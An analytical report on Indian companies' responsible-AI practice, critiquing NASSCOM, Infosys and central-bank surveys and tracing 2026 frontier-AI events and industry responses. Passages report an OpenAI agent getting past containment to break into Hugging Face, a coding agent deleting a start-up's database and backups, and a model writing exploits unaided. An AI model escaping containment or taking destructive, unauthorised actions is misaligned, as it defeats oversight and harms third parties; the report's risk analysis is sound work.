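To learn how far companies have put their promises into practice, NASSCOM has twice surveyed executives in India whose businesses develop or use AI, first in October and November 2023 and again in the same months of 2025. It reports the results by company size and sector, but not separately for IT services firms. The closest sector it reports is technology, media and telecommunications.

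### How NASSCOM asked

In 2023 NASSCOM surveyed 535 senior executives, some through a public call online and others in person at its own events and conferences. It described the exercise as a "dipstick survey", meaning a quick check. Of the respondents, 206 came from large companies, with annual revenue above 2.5 billion rupees, and 64 came from small and medium firms, with revenue of 1 to 2.5 billion. The remaining 265 came from "start-ups", NASSCOM's label for any business with revenue below 1 billion rupees, however old it was.

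Each executive placed their own business on a four-step scale:

- "Matured": the business has mature responsible AI practices and policies.
- "Advancing": it has taken formal steps towards adopting them.
- "Exploring": it has a basic awareness of the subject but no formal strategy.
- "Lagging": it has no such practices.

NASSCOM did not define "mature" any further. The executives then answered nine self-assessment questions based on the Resource Kit and the generative AI guidelines. The published results compare the executives' confidence in nine areas, including data protection, cybersecurity, monitoring, documentation, explainability and legal liability. They were most confident about data protection and least confident about complying with regulations. NASSCOM also asked who should be accountable for responsible AI, whether the business had an ethics board, and what obstacles it faced.

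The second survey covered 574 executives, and NASSCOM published the results in January 2026. Analytics India Magazine's *60% AI-ready Firms Mature on Responsible AI, Gaps Persist* gives most of the figures, which line up with the earlier ones like this:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mature practices, all businesses | 29% | 30% |
| Formal steps under way, all businesses | 31% | 45% |
| Basic awareness or nothing, all businesses | 39% | 25% |
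| Mature practices, large firms | 43% | 46% |
| Mature practices, small and medium firms | 28% | 20% |
| Mature practices, start-ups | 19% | 16% |
| Mature practices, banking, finance and insurance | 38% | 35% |
| Mature practices, technology, media and telecoms | 30% | 31% |
| Mature practices, healthcare | 21% | 18% |

### Was there a clear improvement?

According to *Nearly 60% of Indian businesses confident in scaling AI responsibly* (2026), from the Indian news agency ANI, the survey indicated a "clear year-on-year improvement since 2023". The Tribune's *30% Indian businesses have responsible AI practices* and The Free Press Journal's *60% Of Indian Firms Confident In Scaling AI Have Mature Frameworks* both report that small and medium firms and start-ups were gaining ground. Yet the share of businesses calling themselves mature fell in both groups, as well as in finance and healthcare.

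Some of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. If NASSCOM had picked its respondents at random, about 95 samples in 100 would give a figure within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of the true one, where *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* is the number of people asked. For 30% of 535 executives, this margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. For 28% of the 64 small and medium firms, it is about 11 points, so the true share in 2023 could easily have been anything from 17% to 39%, and the fall to 20% may be due to chance. The margins for large firms and start-ups in 2023 were about 7 and 5 points, and both groups moved by only 3.

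The 14-point rise in formal steps is unlikely to be due to chance. Given the margin of error in both surveys, a change in the overall figures needs to be about 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The claim of improvement is fair if it means that more businesses have started, but there is no sign that more of them have finished.

Even the steady overall figure for maturity may be slightly flattering. Large firms made up 39% of the 2023 sample, small and medium firms 12% and start-ups 50%. If NASSCOM had surveyed the same mix in 2025, the new rates for the three groups would have produced an overall figure of

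0.385 × 46% + 0.120 × 20% + 0.495 × 16% ≈ 28%.

The published figure was 30%, which suggests that the second sample had a higher proportion of large firms, the group most likely to report mature practices. The difference between 28% and 30% is well within the margin of error, but the average can stay level, or even rise, because different companies answered.

Practice may have improved between the two surveys even though the ratings stayed flat. Many businesses moved from simple prediction models to generative AI and then to agents in that time, and their executives may have raised their own standard for "mature". A manager who thought a privacy policy was enough in 2023 might no longer have thought so by 2025. NASSCOM's scale leaves the meaning of "mature" to the person answering, so readers cannot tell from the ratings whether practice improved or stagnated.

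### What the margin of error leaves out

The formula assumes a random sample, and NASSCOM did not draw one in 2023. Executives who answer a public call about responsible AI, or who attend industry conferences, are probably more interested in the subject than those who don't.

Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 businesses have mature practices, and that 8% of these respond to a NASSCOM survey, compared with 4% of the rest. NASSCOM would receive responses from 160 mature businesses and 320 others, and would report that a third were mature when the true share was a fifth. Doubling the number of responses would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would stay at about a third as long as mature businesses remained twice as likely to respond.

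If keen companies were equally over-represented in both surveys, the bias would do less harm to the comparison between the two years, and the rise in formal steps could still be real. But this assumes that NASSCOM recruited in the same way both times and that the same sort of people responded, even as AI became an everyday business tool.

The businesses also rated themselves, which is another source of error. An executive questioned at a NASSCOM event may not want to admit that the company has done nothing, and may not know what its engineers do. One of the survey's results suggests that some ratings were generous. Only 55% of the businesses that called themselves mature in 2023 had an AI ethics board or committee, and the rest had none or were unsure whether one was useful. A company can manage AI well without an ethics board, but it needs someone to settle arguments about risky projects.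 The share with a board or committee rose to 65% in 2025, but the second sample had only about 170 mature businesses, so the increase could just about be chance.

The results on accountability are harder to compare. In 2023, 69% of the executives thought top management or the board should bear most of the responsibility. In 2025, 48% of organisations placed it there and 26% gave it to heads of department. The fall is too large to be chance, but the executives were saying who should be accountable, while the organisations seem to have been reporting who is. If responsibility has moved down the hierarchy, stopping a dangerous project may have become harder, since department heads often have their own delivery targets.

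### The 60% headline

Most of the headlines used the figure "nearly 60%", which is the share with mature practices among businesses that were already confident of scaling AI responsibly. Among all businesses, the share was 30%. Analytics India Magazine explained this correctly in its article, but the article's box of takeaways, "drafted with AI", included the claim that "Nearly 60% of Indian firms have mature Responsible AI frameworks".

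The published figures imply that at most about half of the businesses surveyed were confident. Thirty per cent of 574 is about 172 mature businesses. Even if all of them were confident, they would make up 60% of a group of only about 290. The headline finding is also nearly circular, because an executive who has just rated the company's practices as mature is likely to feel confident about them. The more notable finding is that the other 40% of the confident group felt able to expand their use of AI responsibly without, by their own account, having mature practices for doing so.

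After the first survey, Computer Weekly's *India firms warm to responsible AI* reported that 60% of Indian businesses either had mature responsible AI practices or had taken steps towards them. The equivalent share in 2025 is 75%, a rise of about 15 points. The two headlines don't show this rise because both give 60%, but only the earlier figure covers all respondents.

### Which risks the surveys cover

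In 2025 NASSCOM asked businesses which AI risks they had experienced. Hallucinations were the most common, reported by 56%. Privacy violations had affected 36%, while 35% had used AI whose results they could not explain and 29% had found bias or discrimination that nobody intended. The figure for hallucinations seems low, given how often language models make things up. Some of the other 44% may have used only older kinds of AI, and some may not have checked for hallucinations.

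None of the results in NASSCOM's full 2023 report concerns help with weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. The closest is the cybersecurity item, which measures executives' confidence in meeting their own obligations, not whether anyone had tested what a model could do to other people's systems. Press accounts of the 2025 report do not mention these dangers either.

Asking about past experience would hardly reveal them anyway, because businesses that had suffered a catastrophe would be unable to respond and the rest would have nothing to report. NASSCOM could instead ask about precautions, such as whether a company has ever refused a model because its developer had published no tests for dangerous abilities, who can stop a project against the sales team's wishes, and when that person last did so. Executives could exaggerate here too, but it would be harder to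 do so about a named person and a date than about "maturity".

In the 2025 survey, nearly half of the mature businesses thought their existing frameworks could handle the risks of AI agents, although industry leaders warned that most businesses might need to update theirs. Only 30% of businesses were mature, so those that were both mature and confident about agents made up about 15% of the sample. NASSCOM had not published a code for agents that these businesses could have checked their frameworks against.

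### Infosys surveys its market

Infosys' research arm ran a larger survey in March and April 2025 for *Responsible enterprise AI in the agentic era* (2025), questioning 1,502 executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. ANI reports that they answered online and anonymously, which should have made it easier to admit mistakes. The companies were in the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, France, Australia and New Zealand. None of the respondents was in India, so the survey is evidence about the kind of client that Indian IT firms serve abroad. Infosys also interviewed executives to help interpret the answers, 15 of them according to the report and 40 according to the press release from Infosys (2025).

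Infosys advertised the result that 95% of executives had experienced at least one AI incident in two years. It defined "incident" broadly. Its eight categories include privacy violations, security breaches and "systemic failures", each reported by roughly three in ten executives, but also lack of explainability, which is a property of many models rather than an event. A company could therefore be counted as having had an incident even if it had used an ordinary language model for two years and nothing had gone wrong.

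Respondents rated the damage on a seven-point scale, with the highest rating meaning a threat to the company's existence. Of those who gave a rating, 39% chose one of the top two. But the average reported loss was only about $800,000 over the two years, and 72% of companies reported losing nothing or less than $1 million. For a company with revenue of $1 billion a year, $800,000 is 0.04% of two years' revenue. The average excludes fines and damage to reputation, and Infosys found that executives who reported reputational damage tended to give higher severity ratings. Even so, it seems unlikely that two in five of these companies came close to ruin.

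Infosys asked companies about specific practices and scored the answers against its own standard, rather than letting companies judge their own maturity. For example, it listed seven safety measures, such as continuous monitoring, access controls and human oversight, and expected a company to have at least five. Only 4% did. On the whole test, 2% of companies counted as "leaders", 15% as "followers" and 83% as "beginners", with a handful of "laggards" below them. The companies differ from those in NASSCOM's surveys, so Infosys's 2% and NASSCOM's 30% do not measure the same thing. But the size of the gap suggests that a maturity figure depends heavily on who sets the standard.

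Infosys has an interest in setting a high standard for responsible AI, because it sells services to help companies meet it. The report recommends a central responsible AI office and built-in guardrails, then describes Infosys's Scan, Shield and Steer services. It also promotes the finding that leaders lost 39% less per AI project than other companies ($10,700 against $17,600). But the survey included only 25 leaders, too few to support a strong conclusion. Followers and beginners lost the same amount per project, so this evidence gives a client no reason to expect savings from paying to move up from beginner to follower.

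To its credit, Infosys published results that do little to help its sales. Companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI had 16% higher losses than those with smaller teams. Infosys suggests that larger teams oversee more projects and notice more of what goes wrong. This is plausible, though Infosys acknowledges that its correlations have several possible explanations. Any survey of incidents has the same problem, because a company that looks carefully for failures may appear more dangerous than one that doesn't.

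As in NASSCOM's surveys, most of the listed harms are ones a client would blame on its supplier. None of the eight categories is specifically for catastrophic misuse or an AI system that resists control, though an executive could have reported either under security breaches or systemic failures. Among the 611 respondents who had heard of AI agents, 86% expected agents to bring additional risks and compliance challenges.

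### What the central bank found

India's central bank is a better source on actual practice, at least in finance, because it sells no AI services and chose which institutions to survey. Between February and May 2025, the Reserve Bank of India (2025) surveyed 612 of the banks and other financial institutions it supervises, which together held close to 90% of the sector's assets. Only 127 of them (21%) were using or developing AI.

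The Reserve Bank asked these 127 about particular safeguards:

| Safeguard | Share of the 127 institutions |
|---|---|
| Tests for bias and fairness, during development only | 35% |
| A person involved in the system's decisions | 28% |
| Monitoring for changes in the data or the model | 21% |
| Audit logs | 18% |
| Regular audits | 14% |
| Real-time monitoring of performance | 14% |

About a third of respondents, mainly large banks, had some kind of board-level framework for AI, and a quarter had a formal process for dealing with AI incidents.

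In NASSCOM's survey a few months later, 35% of businesses in banking, finance and insurance described their practices as mature. If maturity requires regular audits, no more than 14% of the institutions in the Reserve Bank's survey could have qualified. The samples differ, since the Reserve Bank's included many small lenders and no insurers. Both surveys rely on self-reported answers, but a bank that falsely tells the Reserve Bank it keeps an audit log runs the risk that the Reserve Bank, as its supervisor, will ask to see it.

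The low figures are somewhat less alarming because most of the institutions relied on simple rule-based programs or moderately complex models. A chatbot that follows a fixed script needs less monitoring than an agent that can issue refunds. The safeguards will matter more as banks adopt systems like the one the Hyderabad firm built.

The institutions named data privacy, cybersecurity, governance and loss of reputation as their main risks. The Reserve Bank of India also considered the danger that many lenders using similar models might all react to a shock in the same way and make a crisis worse. No single bank could see this danger from its own records, and a bank could contribute to it even with every safeguard in the table.

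### Two more commercial surveys

Sellers of AI services have published other surveys of Indian companies, which also found fewer working controls than NASSCOM's maturity ratings suggest. In September 2026 the software company ServiceNow released a survey of 4,500 senior leaders, including 350 in India. The Pioneer's *Only 22% Indian firms have AI governance* (2026) reports that 54% of the Indian organisations were deploying AI agents, but only 22% had the necessary governance. IANS's *India’s enterprise AI investment surges 119 pc but governance lags* (2026) describes this governance as processes for testing, auditing and risk assessment. ServiceNow sells software for managing this sort of work, but its figure is compatible with NASSCOM's 75%, because a company that has taken formal steps may not have tested anything yet.

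*Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), a survey of technology, security and risk chiefs in India by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, gives more detail, but its evidence is weaker. It found that 60% of organisations had basic AI policies, but only 19% had carried out structured risk assessments and 15% had incident plans specific to AI. The consultancy does not state how many people answered. One of its figures, 40.74%, matches 11 out of 27, and nearly all the others also fit a total of 27. If that was the sample, the 19% represents five people, and the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 37%.

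In the same survey, only 22% of the organisations investigated AI-specific risks when they chose a supplier, such as an IT services firm, while 45% relied on their usual checks. A sample of 27 executives cannot represent Indian business, let alone the foreign banks and retailers that provide most of the IT services industry's revenue. But if other clients are similar, most do not ask their suppliers even ordinary questions about AI, and suppliers that address dangerous capabilities only when clients ask may not do so for a long time.

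## How the industry responded to the frontier AI incidents of 2026

Surveys record how ready executives think their companies are. In 2026 a series of events tested NASSCOM, DSCI and the IT services firms in practice, starting with a model that its developer considered too dangerous to release.

### Mythos and NASSCOM's request

In April the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to *Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing* (2026), a briefing by the Indian IT services firm LTM (formerly LTIMindtree), the model could find flaws in the major operating systems and browsers. It could also write working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) within a few hours and without human help.

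Anthropic kept Mythos from the public but gave about 50 organisations early access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before attackers obtained something similar. Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase took part. Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic's Mythos Despite Security Concerns* pointed out that no Indian company did.

In a digest of its research in January 2026, three months before Mythos, NASSCOM's sister body DSCI (2026) listed "AI-driven zero-day discovery and weaponisation" among the threats to Indian organisations. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix. The list came from a study that DSCI wrote with Palo Alto Networks, an American security company that later joined Project Glasswing. DSCI named this dangerous capability more precisely than NASSCOM does in its codes. But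 it presented the capability as something attackers would use against Indian companies, and did not suggest that those companies test for it in the models they build with.

NASSCOM wrote to Anthropic to ask that Indian firms join the programme. The Mainstream's *India seeks early access to Anthropic's Mythos AI to strengthen cyber defence* quotes a NASSCOM statement warning that "the potential for cascading, cross-border risk becomes significantly higher" as AI becomes able to combine flaws in different systems. This warning is stronger than anything about cyberattacks in NASSCOM's codes.

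The request was sensible, since companies around the world run software that Indian firms wrote or maintain, and a flaw is easier to fix if the maintainer finds it first. Access to Mythos would also help the firms commercially, because they could offer clients a check that few competitors could match. By 17 April the payment companies Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 had also pressed Anthropic for access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026).

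LTM's briefing for clients explains how Mythos changes the speed and cost of cyberattacks, what this means for banks, insurers and hospitals, and how to prepare "before the disclosure wave arrives". The "wave" refers to the large number of flaws that Glasswing's partners would find and then make public. Each published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so a company that is slow to install it becomes an easier target. LTM sells this sort of work, but the advice is useful, because installing repairs quickly would help against catastrophic attacks as well as small ones.

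### A government warning and some tests

On 26 April the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cyber security agency, issued a high-severity advisory on attacks that use frontier AI. The law firm Khaitan & Co summarises it in Mondaq's *Frontier AI Risk Defence*. CERT-In expects organisations to monitor their systems in real time, fix flaws promptly and plan for several attacks at once. It also expects them to decide in advance who will handle the technical, legal and regulatory sides of an emergency, and to rehearse their response. It advises small firms to install updates, use trusted systems and quickly report anything suspicious, and individuals to use strong authentication and watch for AI-written scams.

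The advisory has less legal force than the directions CERT-In issued in 2022, but Khaitan & Co warns that the agency has sometimes made companies show that they followed its advisories. Khaitan also thinks many existing emergency plans would fall short, because companies wrote them for one incident at a time and assumed they would have days to respond. IT services firms have particular reason to worry, because if attackers found a flaw in software that a firm maintains for forty clients, the same engineers could have to handle forty emergencies at once.

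NASSCOM could have passed the advice on to its members with additions for firms in that position. It had issued a public advisory to members on the situation in the Middle East in March, but it does not appear to have published one on Mythos. It may have given advice privately. DSCI runs a threat intelligence portal for its members and produces monthly threat reports, and private warnings about unrepaired software are often safer because public ones also inform attackers. The public record includes NASSCOM's requests to Anthropic but cannot establish what it asked of its own members.

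In late May, unnamed officials told Bloomberg that Infosys and TCS, two of NASSCOM's largest members, were testing their own software in secure environments. They said Infosys also wanted to write repairs for Finacle, its widely used banking software (Bloomberg Law, *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws*, 2026). Neither firm had access to Mythos, and The Paypers' *India tests banking and ID systems against Mythos AI threat* reports that both used Claude Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model.

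This is the best evidence from 2026 that Indian IT firms treated a frontier model's abilities as a reason to examine their own products. It is harder to judge how much this reveals about their priorities, because a serious flaw in Finacle would be a disaster for Infosys and the banks that use it, and the finance minister had already called bankers and regulators together about Mythos. Neither firm answered Bloomberg's questions, so the number of flaws they found is not public.

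The tests also had a technical limit. In July, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, estimated that existing models could handle 60–70% of the government's own testing, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). Ten days later, IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) used the same figure for a different claim, the share of Mythos's capabilities that the substitutes offered. In either case, the missing part is likely to include the flaws that are hardest to find. If a banking system had 20 serious flaws and the weaker model found 13, an attacker with a stronger model could still exploit the other seven.

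### Who received Mythos

On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that fewer than ten Indian organisations, some government and some private, had received access. The major IT services firms were not among them, according to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026), which retells an Economic Times report. The names were secret, so a smaller IT firm could have been included.

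The large Indian firms looked like good candidates for partnership with Anthropic, which said that many of its new partners maintain code that organisations around the world depend on. That description fits TCS and Infosys well. Partners also had to meet strict security standards, but there is no public sign that this requirement kept the large Indian firms out. The Economic Times sent questions to NASSCOM, TCS, Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra, and none had replied when it published.

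On 11 June, TCS announced a partnership with Anthropic under which 50,000 of its staff would use Claude (IANS's *TCS to empower 50,000 associates with Claude AI* (2026)). The next day, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business Today's *Indian IT's AI partnerships face first sovereignty scare* (2026) predicted little immediate damage to the Indian firms but said the episode raised questions about their dependence on foreign AI.

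Much of the advice that followed was about continuity. The advisory firm HFS Research recommended in *Anthropic pulling the plug* (2026) that Indian IT companies adopt open-source alternatives and build systems that can switch between models. This could improve safety by letting a firm quickly drop a model that turns out to be dangerous, but it could also put an untested model into a working system overnight. A bank's tests of the first model would reveal little about the second, so a careful firm would have to repeat them after each switch.

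CERT-In itself received access to Mythos only around the start of November, six months after its advisory. It planned to begin slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", ministry sources said in Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). This caution is reasonable, since using a powerful hacking model on the national identity system could cause accidents.

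### Agents outside their test environments

From July, there were reports of AI agents leaving their test environments, another danger that NASSCOM's codes barely cover. In the first widely discussed case, an OpenAI agent got out of its controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) describes how the incidents renewed an argument in India about binding rules.

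Companies that use AI agents were already cautious. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reported in September that they were restricting what agents could do, which systems they could enter and when a person had to step in. It cited a report by Infosys and HFS Research on 500 companies worldwide. Nearly 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rule-based tasks, and 16% had deployed agents across the whole company. Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

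Infosys and HFS published these figures earlier in the year, so they cannot show a reaction to the July incident, and they cover global companies rather than Indian ones in particular. The figures do suggest that most companies had tightly restricted their agents for ordinary business reasons. Infosys and HFS attributed this to poor governance, limited access to data and unclear accountability. Only 16% of companies thought their cyber security could readily handle threats specific to agents.

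The executives Business Standard interviewed mostly wanted to limit the damage from a mistake. Sharda Tickoo, who runs the security company TrendAI in India, preferred several specialised agents to one with access to everything. She and others regarded a kill switch, which NASSCOM's Playbook recommends, as the last line of defence.

For example, suppose the bank's complaints agent falls for a fraudster's instruction once in 100,000 complaints, however the bank designs it. If the agent can read the accounts of all two million customers, one such mistake could expose every account before anybody can switch it off. If the bank's systems let it open only the complainant's account, it will make the mistake just as often, but each mistake will expose only one account.

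Arun Ramchandran, chief executive of the engineering firm QBurst, went further and advised most companies to use cheaper, less capable models for now. This was partly because he saw a conflict between a model's capability and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. He traced the problem to the way developers train models with rewards. If the bank had followed his advice, its complaints agent would not have had hacking abilities it didn't need. The bank would also have saved money, so this is one of the few precautions against severe harm that a client might welcome on cost alone.

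Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at Cognizant, an American IT services firm with a large Indian workforce, warned that agents could behave in risky ways when they interact with one another. His concern is about the technology itself and goes beyond anything in the risk warnings Wipro gives its investors.

These limits apply to agents that a company runs for itself or for a client. They would not have stopped the July incident, which began inside a developer's own tests. An Indian IT firm does not control those tests, but as a large customer it could ask how the developer contains its models and make the answer a condition of the contract. TCS and HCLTech are now in a good position to ask. HCLTech signed its own partnership with Anthropic in October. The New Indian Express' *HCLTech partners with Anthropic to expand enterprise AI deployment with safety controls* (2026) describes the partnership's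 focus on safety, cyber security and governance. The plan includes a business unit devoted to Anthropic and a centre to develop agents.

### The breach claims of August

In August, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks cybercrime, reported that a hacker claimed to have taken staff records from several IT firms' accounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The records included more than 800,000 from TCS, 250,000 from HCLTech and 20,000 from Hexaware, with names, employee numbers, emails, phone numbers and addresses. Nothing in Business Standard's *IT companies play down data breach incidents; experts not convinced* (2026) suggests that the hacker used AI, but the case still shows how the firms behave when something has gone wrong and clients are watching.

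The three firms told the stock exchange that any exposed information was old and limited. Cognizant was more open about its own breach, dated 21 April. It notified the people affected and offered them two years of identity theft protection, including up to $1 million in insurance.

Sunny Nehra, who founded a security firm, thought the leaked files were consistent with genuine exports from Microsoft's systems, whatever their age. He also noted that calling the data old could help the firms legally. If the breach happened before the main duties in India's data protection act took effect, they could argue that its deadlines and penalties did not apply. He called this distinction legitimate but "convenient".

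Srinivas L, joint chief executive of the security company 63SATS Cybertech, considered the breach technically minor but potentially serious for business, since "trust is the actual product we sell". He disagreed that old data are harmless. People change their passwords, but a four-year-old record of who reports to whom still helps a criminal choose a target. It would be even more useful to someone who can use AI to imitate a manager's voice.

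According to the experts, admitting a problem can bring questions from clients, scrutiny from regulators, and duties under existing contracts to notify customers and insurers. Clients put notice clauses into contracts so that they hear about problems quickly. But if an admission could seriously harm the supplier, its lawyers will want to be very sure of the facts first, and the clause may delay the warning it was meant to produce.

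The same incentive would apply if an engineer at one of these firms found an AI agent doing something dangerous. The firm may be the only party that knows about an agent's near miss, whereas stolen staff records tend to surface when a hacker boasts about them or tries to sell them.

### DSCI's guide to liability

On 30 October DSCI published its guide to liability for AI agents. Rediff linked the timing to the July incident and reported that Vinayak Godse, DSCI's chief executive, wanted to move the discussion of AI safety "from principle to practice". DSCI presents the guide as a live discussion paper that it will update with the industry's comments, so it is not binding on companies or courts.

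DSCI explains how "established binding doctrines", the legal principles that courts already apply, cover a system with parts from many suppliers. It proposes no new standards. The press accounts do not name the doctrines. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a reference work for lawyers, explains that Indian law mainly extends older rules to AI, including those on consumer protection, information technology and crime. Contract and negligence law would presumably apply too.

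Business Standard's *Data Security Council unveils AI liability guide for Indian enterprises* (2026) names five groups that share responsibility with the model's provider. The second and third columns below apply the six categories to the bank's agent.

| Group | Who this might be | What they could do to prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| User organisation | The bank | Let the agent open only the complainant's account |
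| Service provider or integrator | The Hyderabad firm | Test whole sequences of actions before launch |
| Product company or start-up | The maker of the bank's complaints software | Restrict what the agent can change |
| Tool or framework provider | The maker of the software that connects the model to other systems | Record and check each action |
| Cloud or infrastructure provider | The owner of the servers | Detect and cut off unusual traffic |
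| Model provider | The developer of the open-weight model | Test for hacking ability before release |

Every group in the table could have prevented some of the harm, which supports DSCI's main argument. DSCI calls a simple choice between blaming the user and blaming a supplier "legally flawed" and "commercially paralysing". In a real case from April, a coding agent deleted the database and all the backups of the start-up PocketOS, according to its founder. Cursor had supplied the agent and Anthropic the model. ThePrint describes an IIT Madras paper that uses the case to ask who should be liable.

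The conclusion that responsibility is shared also suits DSCI, whose board includes both buyers and sellers of technology. In April 2026 its nine directors included a president at TCS, the head of Cisco's Indian business and the security chief of the HDFC group, which owns one of India's largest banks. The chair, Neelam Dhawan, sits on the boards of Tech Mahindra and Fractal. A guide that put most of the burden on buyers or sellers would have been hard to agree on, though this does not make the argument for shared responsibility wrong.

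DSCI's most specific point is that liability depends on who hosts the model. A company that uses a model on someone else's servers shares liability with its suppliers, but one that runs and controls the model itself will probably bear most of it, because control removes what DSCI calls the "external liability shield". In *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (2026), the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas had similarly advised India to base liability on control.

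The principle gives the people best placed to prevent an accident a reason to do so, but it can also discourage caution. By running the model on its own servers, the bank keeps customers' data in-house, records everything the agent does and can shut it down at once. If this control brings more liability, the bank's lawyers may prefer a rented model over which the bank has less control. A court that looked only at who controlled the system on the day of the accident would also overlook the developer of an open-weight model, which gave up control on release but had the best chance to discover that the model was dangerous.

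Existing law would be hardest to use in cases of severe harm to outsiders. If someone hijacked the bank's agent and used it to break into a hospital, the hospital would have to use other companies' private records to work out which of the six groups was at fault. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas explains that the European Union has made such claims easier. Courts there can order defendants to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume that a defect caused the damage unless the defendant proves otherwise. DSCI set out to explain existing Indian law, so it offers the hospital no such help.

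### The template that came first

A year before the July incident, DSCI had published more practical advice on preventing such an accident. Its *AI Security, Privacy & Governance Policy Template* (2025) contains 23 items on agents. A company that adopts them would limit what its agents may do on their own, give each agent access only to the data it needs, record how the agent uses that data, and watch for suspicious behaviour in real time. It would also simulate several agents together to check for unexpected behaviour, and install fail-safes against actions that could cause "significant harm or disruption" and a way to halt the agents and return to an earlier state.

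This goes well beyond NASSCOM's Playbook. The item on data access, for instance, would have stopped the complaints agent from opening strangers' accounts. The template also has a committee approve new AI projects, and provides for people with the expertise and authority to overrule an AI system. This partly answers who can stop a project, though the company chooses the committee's members and the business units have seats on it.

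The template is much weaker on dangerous capabilities. One item has the committee restrict access to "dual-use" technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, and monitor how people use it, but DSCI does not name the harmful uses. Its criteria for choosing a model include accuracy, cost of computing, bias and security, but not whether the model can write exploits or help with weapons. Suppliers should tell the company about weaknesses in their products, but the company has no duty to warn suppliers or other users of the same model about what it finds.

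A company could use the template to make an accident less likely and the liability guide to estimate who would pay for one. Prevention matters far more for catastrophic risk, but DSCI's template lets companies tick only the items they want, so a company can choose customer feedback and leave out fail-safes.

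## Comparison with the safety commitments of frontier developers

NASSCOM and DSCI wrote their codes mostly for ordinary business uses of AI. The companies that train the most capable models have a different kind of rules, called frontier safety frameworks. These are written plans for finding out whether a new model has dangerous abilities and deciding what to do if it does.

Developers revise these frameworks often, but since July 2025 several of them have shared a standard, the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It is useful to compare with NASSCOM's codes because competing companies have agreed to follow it. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is compulsory. Independent experts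 drafted the code, and the chairs listed in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) include some well-known academic researchers.

### From a named danger to a decision

Neither the bank nor the firm in Hyderabad knew that the open-weight model inside the bank's complaints agent was very good at breaking into computer systems. The model's developer would probably have found this out by following the EU chapter, which the Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) explains step by step.

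The developer first lists the dangers, and must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other serious risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. It then describes how each danger could come about. For cyberattacks, it might describe a criminal with little training who uses the model to break into a power company's network and cut off a city's electricity.

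The developer then tests the model. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, and some are red teaming. A third kind, the human uplift study, measures how much the model helps a person. For example, the developer might ask 80 novices to break into a practice network, giving half of them the model and the other half only a search engine. If 18 of the 40 with the model succeed (45%) and 6 of the 40 without it do (15%), the uplift is 30 percentage points. With groups this small, the margin of error is about 19 points, so the true uplift could be anywhere from 11 to 49 points, and a cautious developer would plan for the upper end.

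The developer then compares its estimate of each risk with limits, or risk tiers, that it set in advance. These must be measurable and based on what the model can do, such as "lets a novice break into a well-defended network". CSET considers the timing critical, because a company that chose its limit a week before a launch, after seeing the results, would be tempted to choose one that its model stayed within.

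If the model is over the limit, the developer adds safeguards and assesses it again. It could train the model to refuse requests for hacking, filter its answers, or give access only to customers it has checked. An open-weight model leaves fewer options, since anyone who downloads it can remove the filters. The developer may have to remove the ability itself or keep the weights private. It should release the model only when each risk, such as biological misuse or hacking, is acceptable on its own.

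Under the EU chapter, severity means harm to the public, whereas NASSCOM's risk tool counts mostly damage to the firm.

Developers record all this in a framework, which explains their general method and its limits, and in a separate report on each model, which justifies the decision to release it. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests frontier models, has published a template for the framework, based mainly on the EU chapter. It includes a space for the developer to estimate when its models will reach the next tier. The template is in the public domain, so NASSCOM could adapt it for Indian developers without payment or permission.

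The method has weaknesses. Developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They need to publish only summaries of the two documents, and only in limited circumstances, so the engineer in Hyderabad might never see the results on hacking. Practice has also lagged behind the texts. In 2025 CSET cited one review in which fewer than half the companies reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. OpenAI had a framework for years before its agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the model had got past an internal mechanism that was supposed to keep it off the web.

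### Seoul, New Delhi, Washington and Paris

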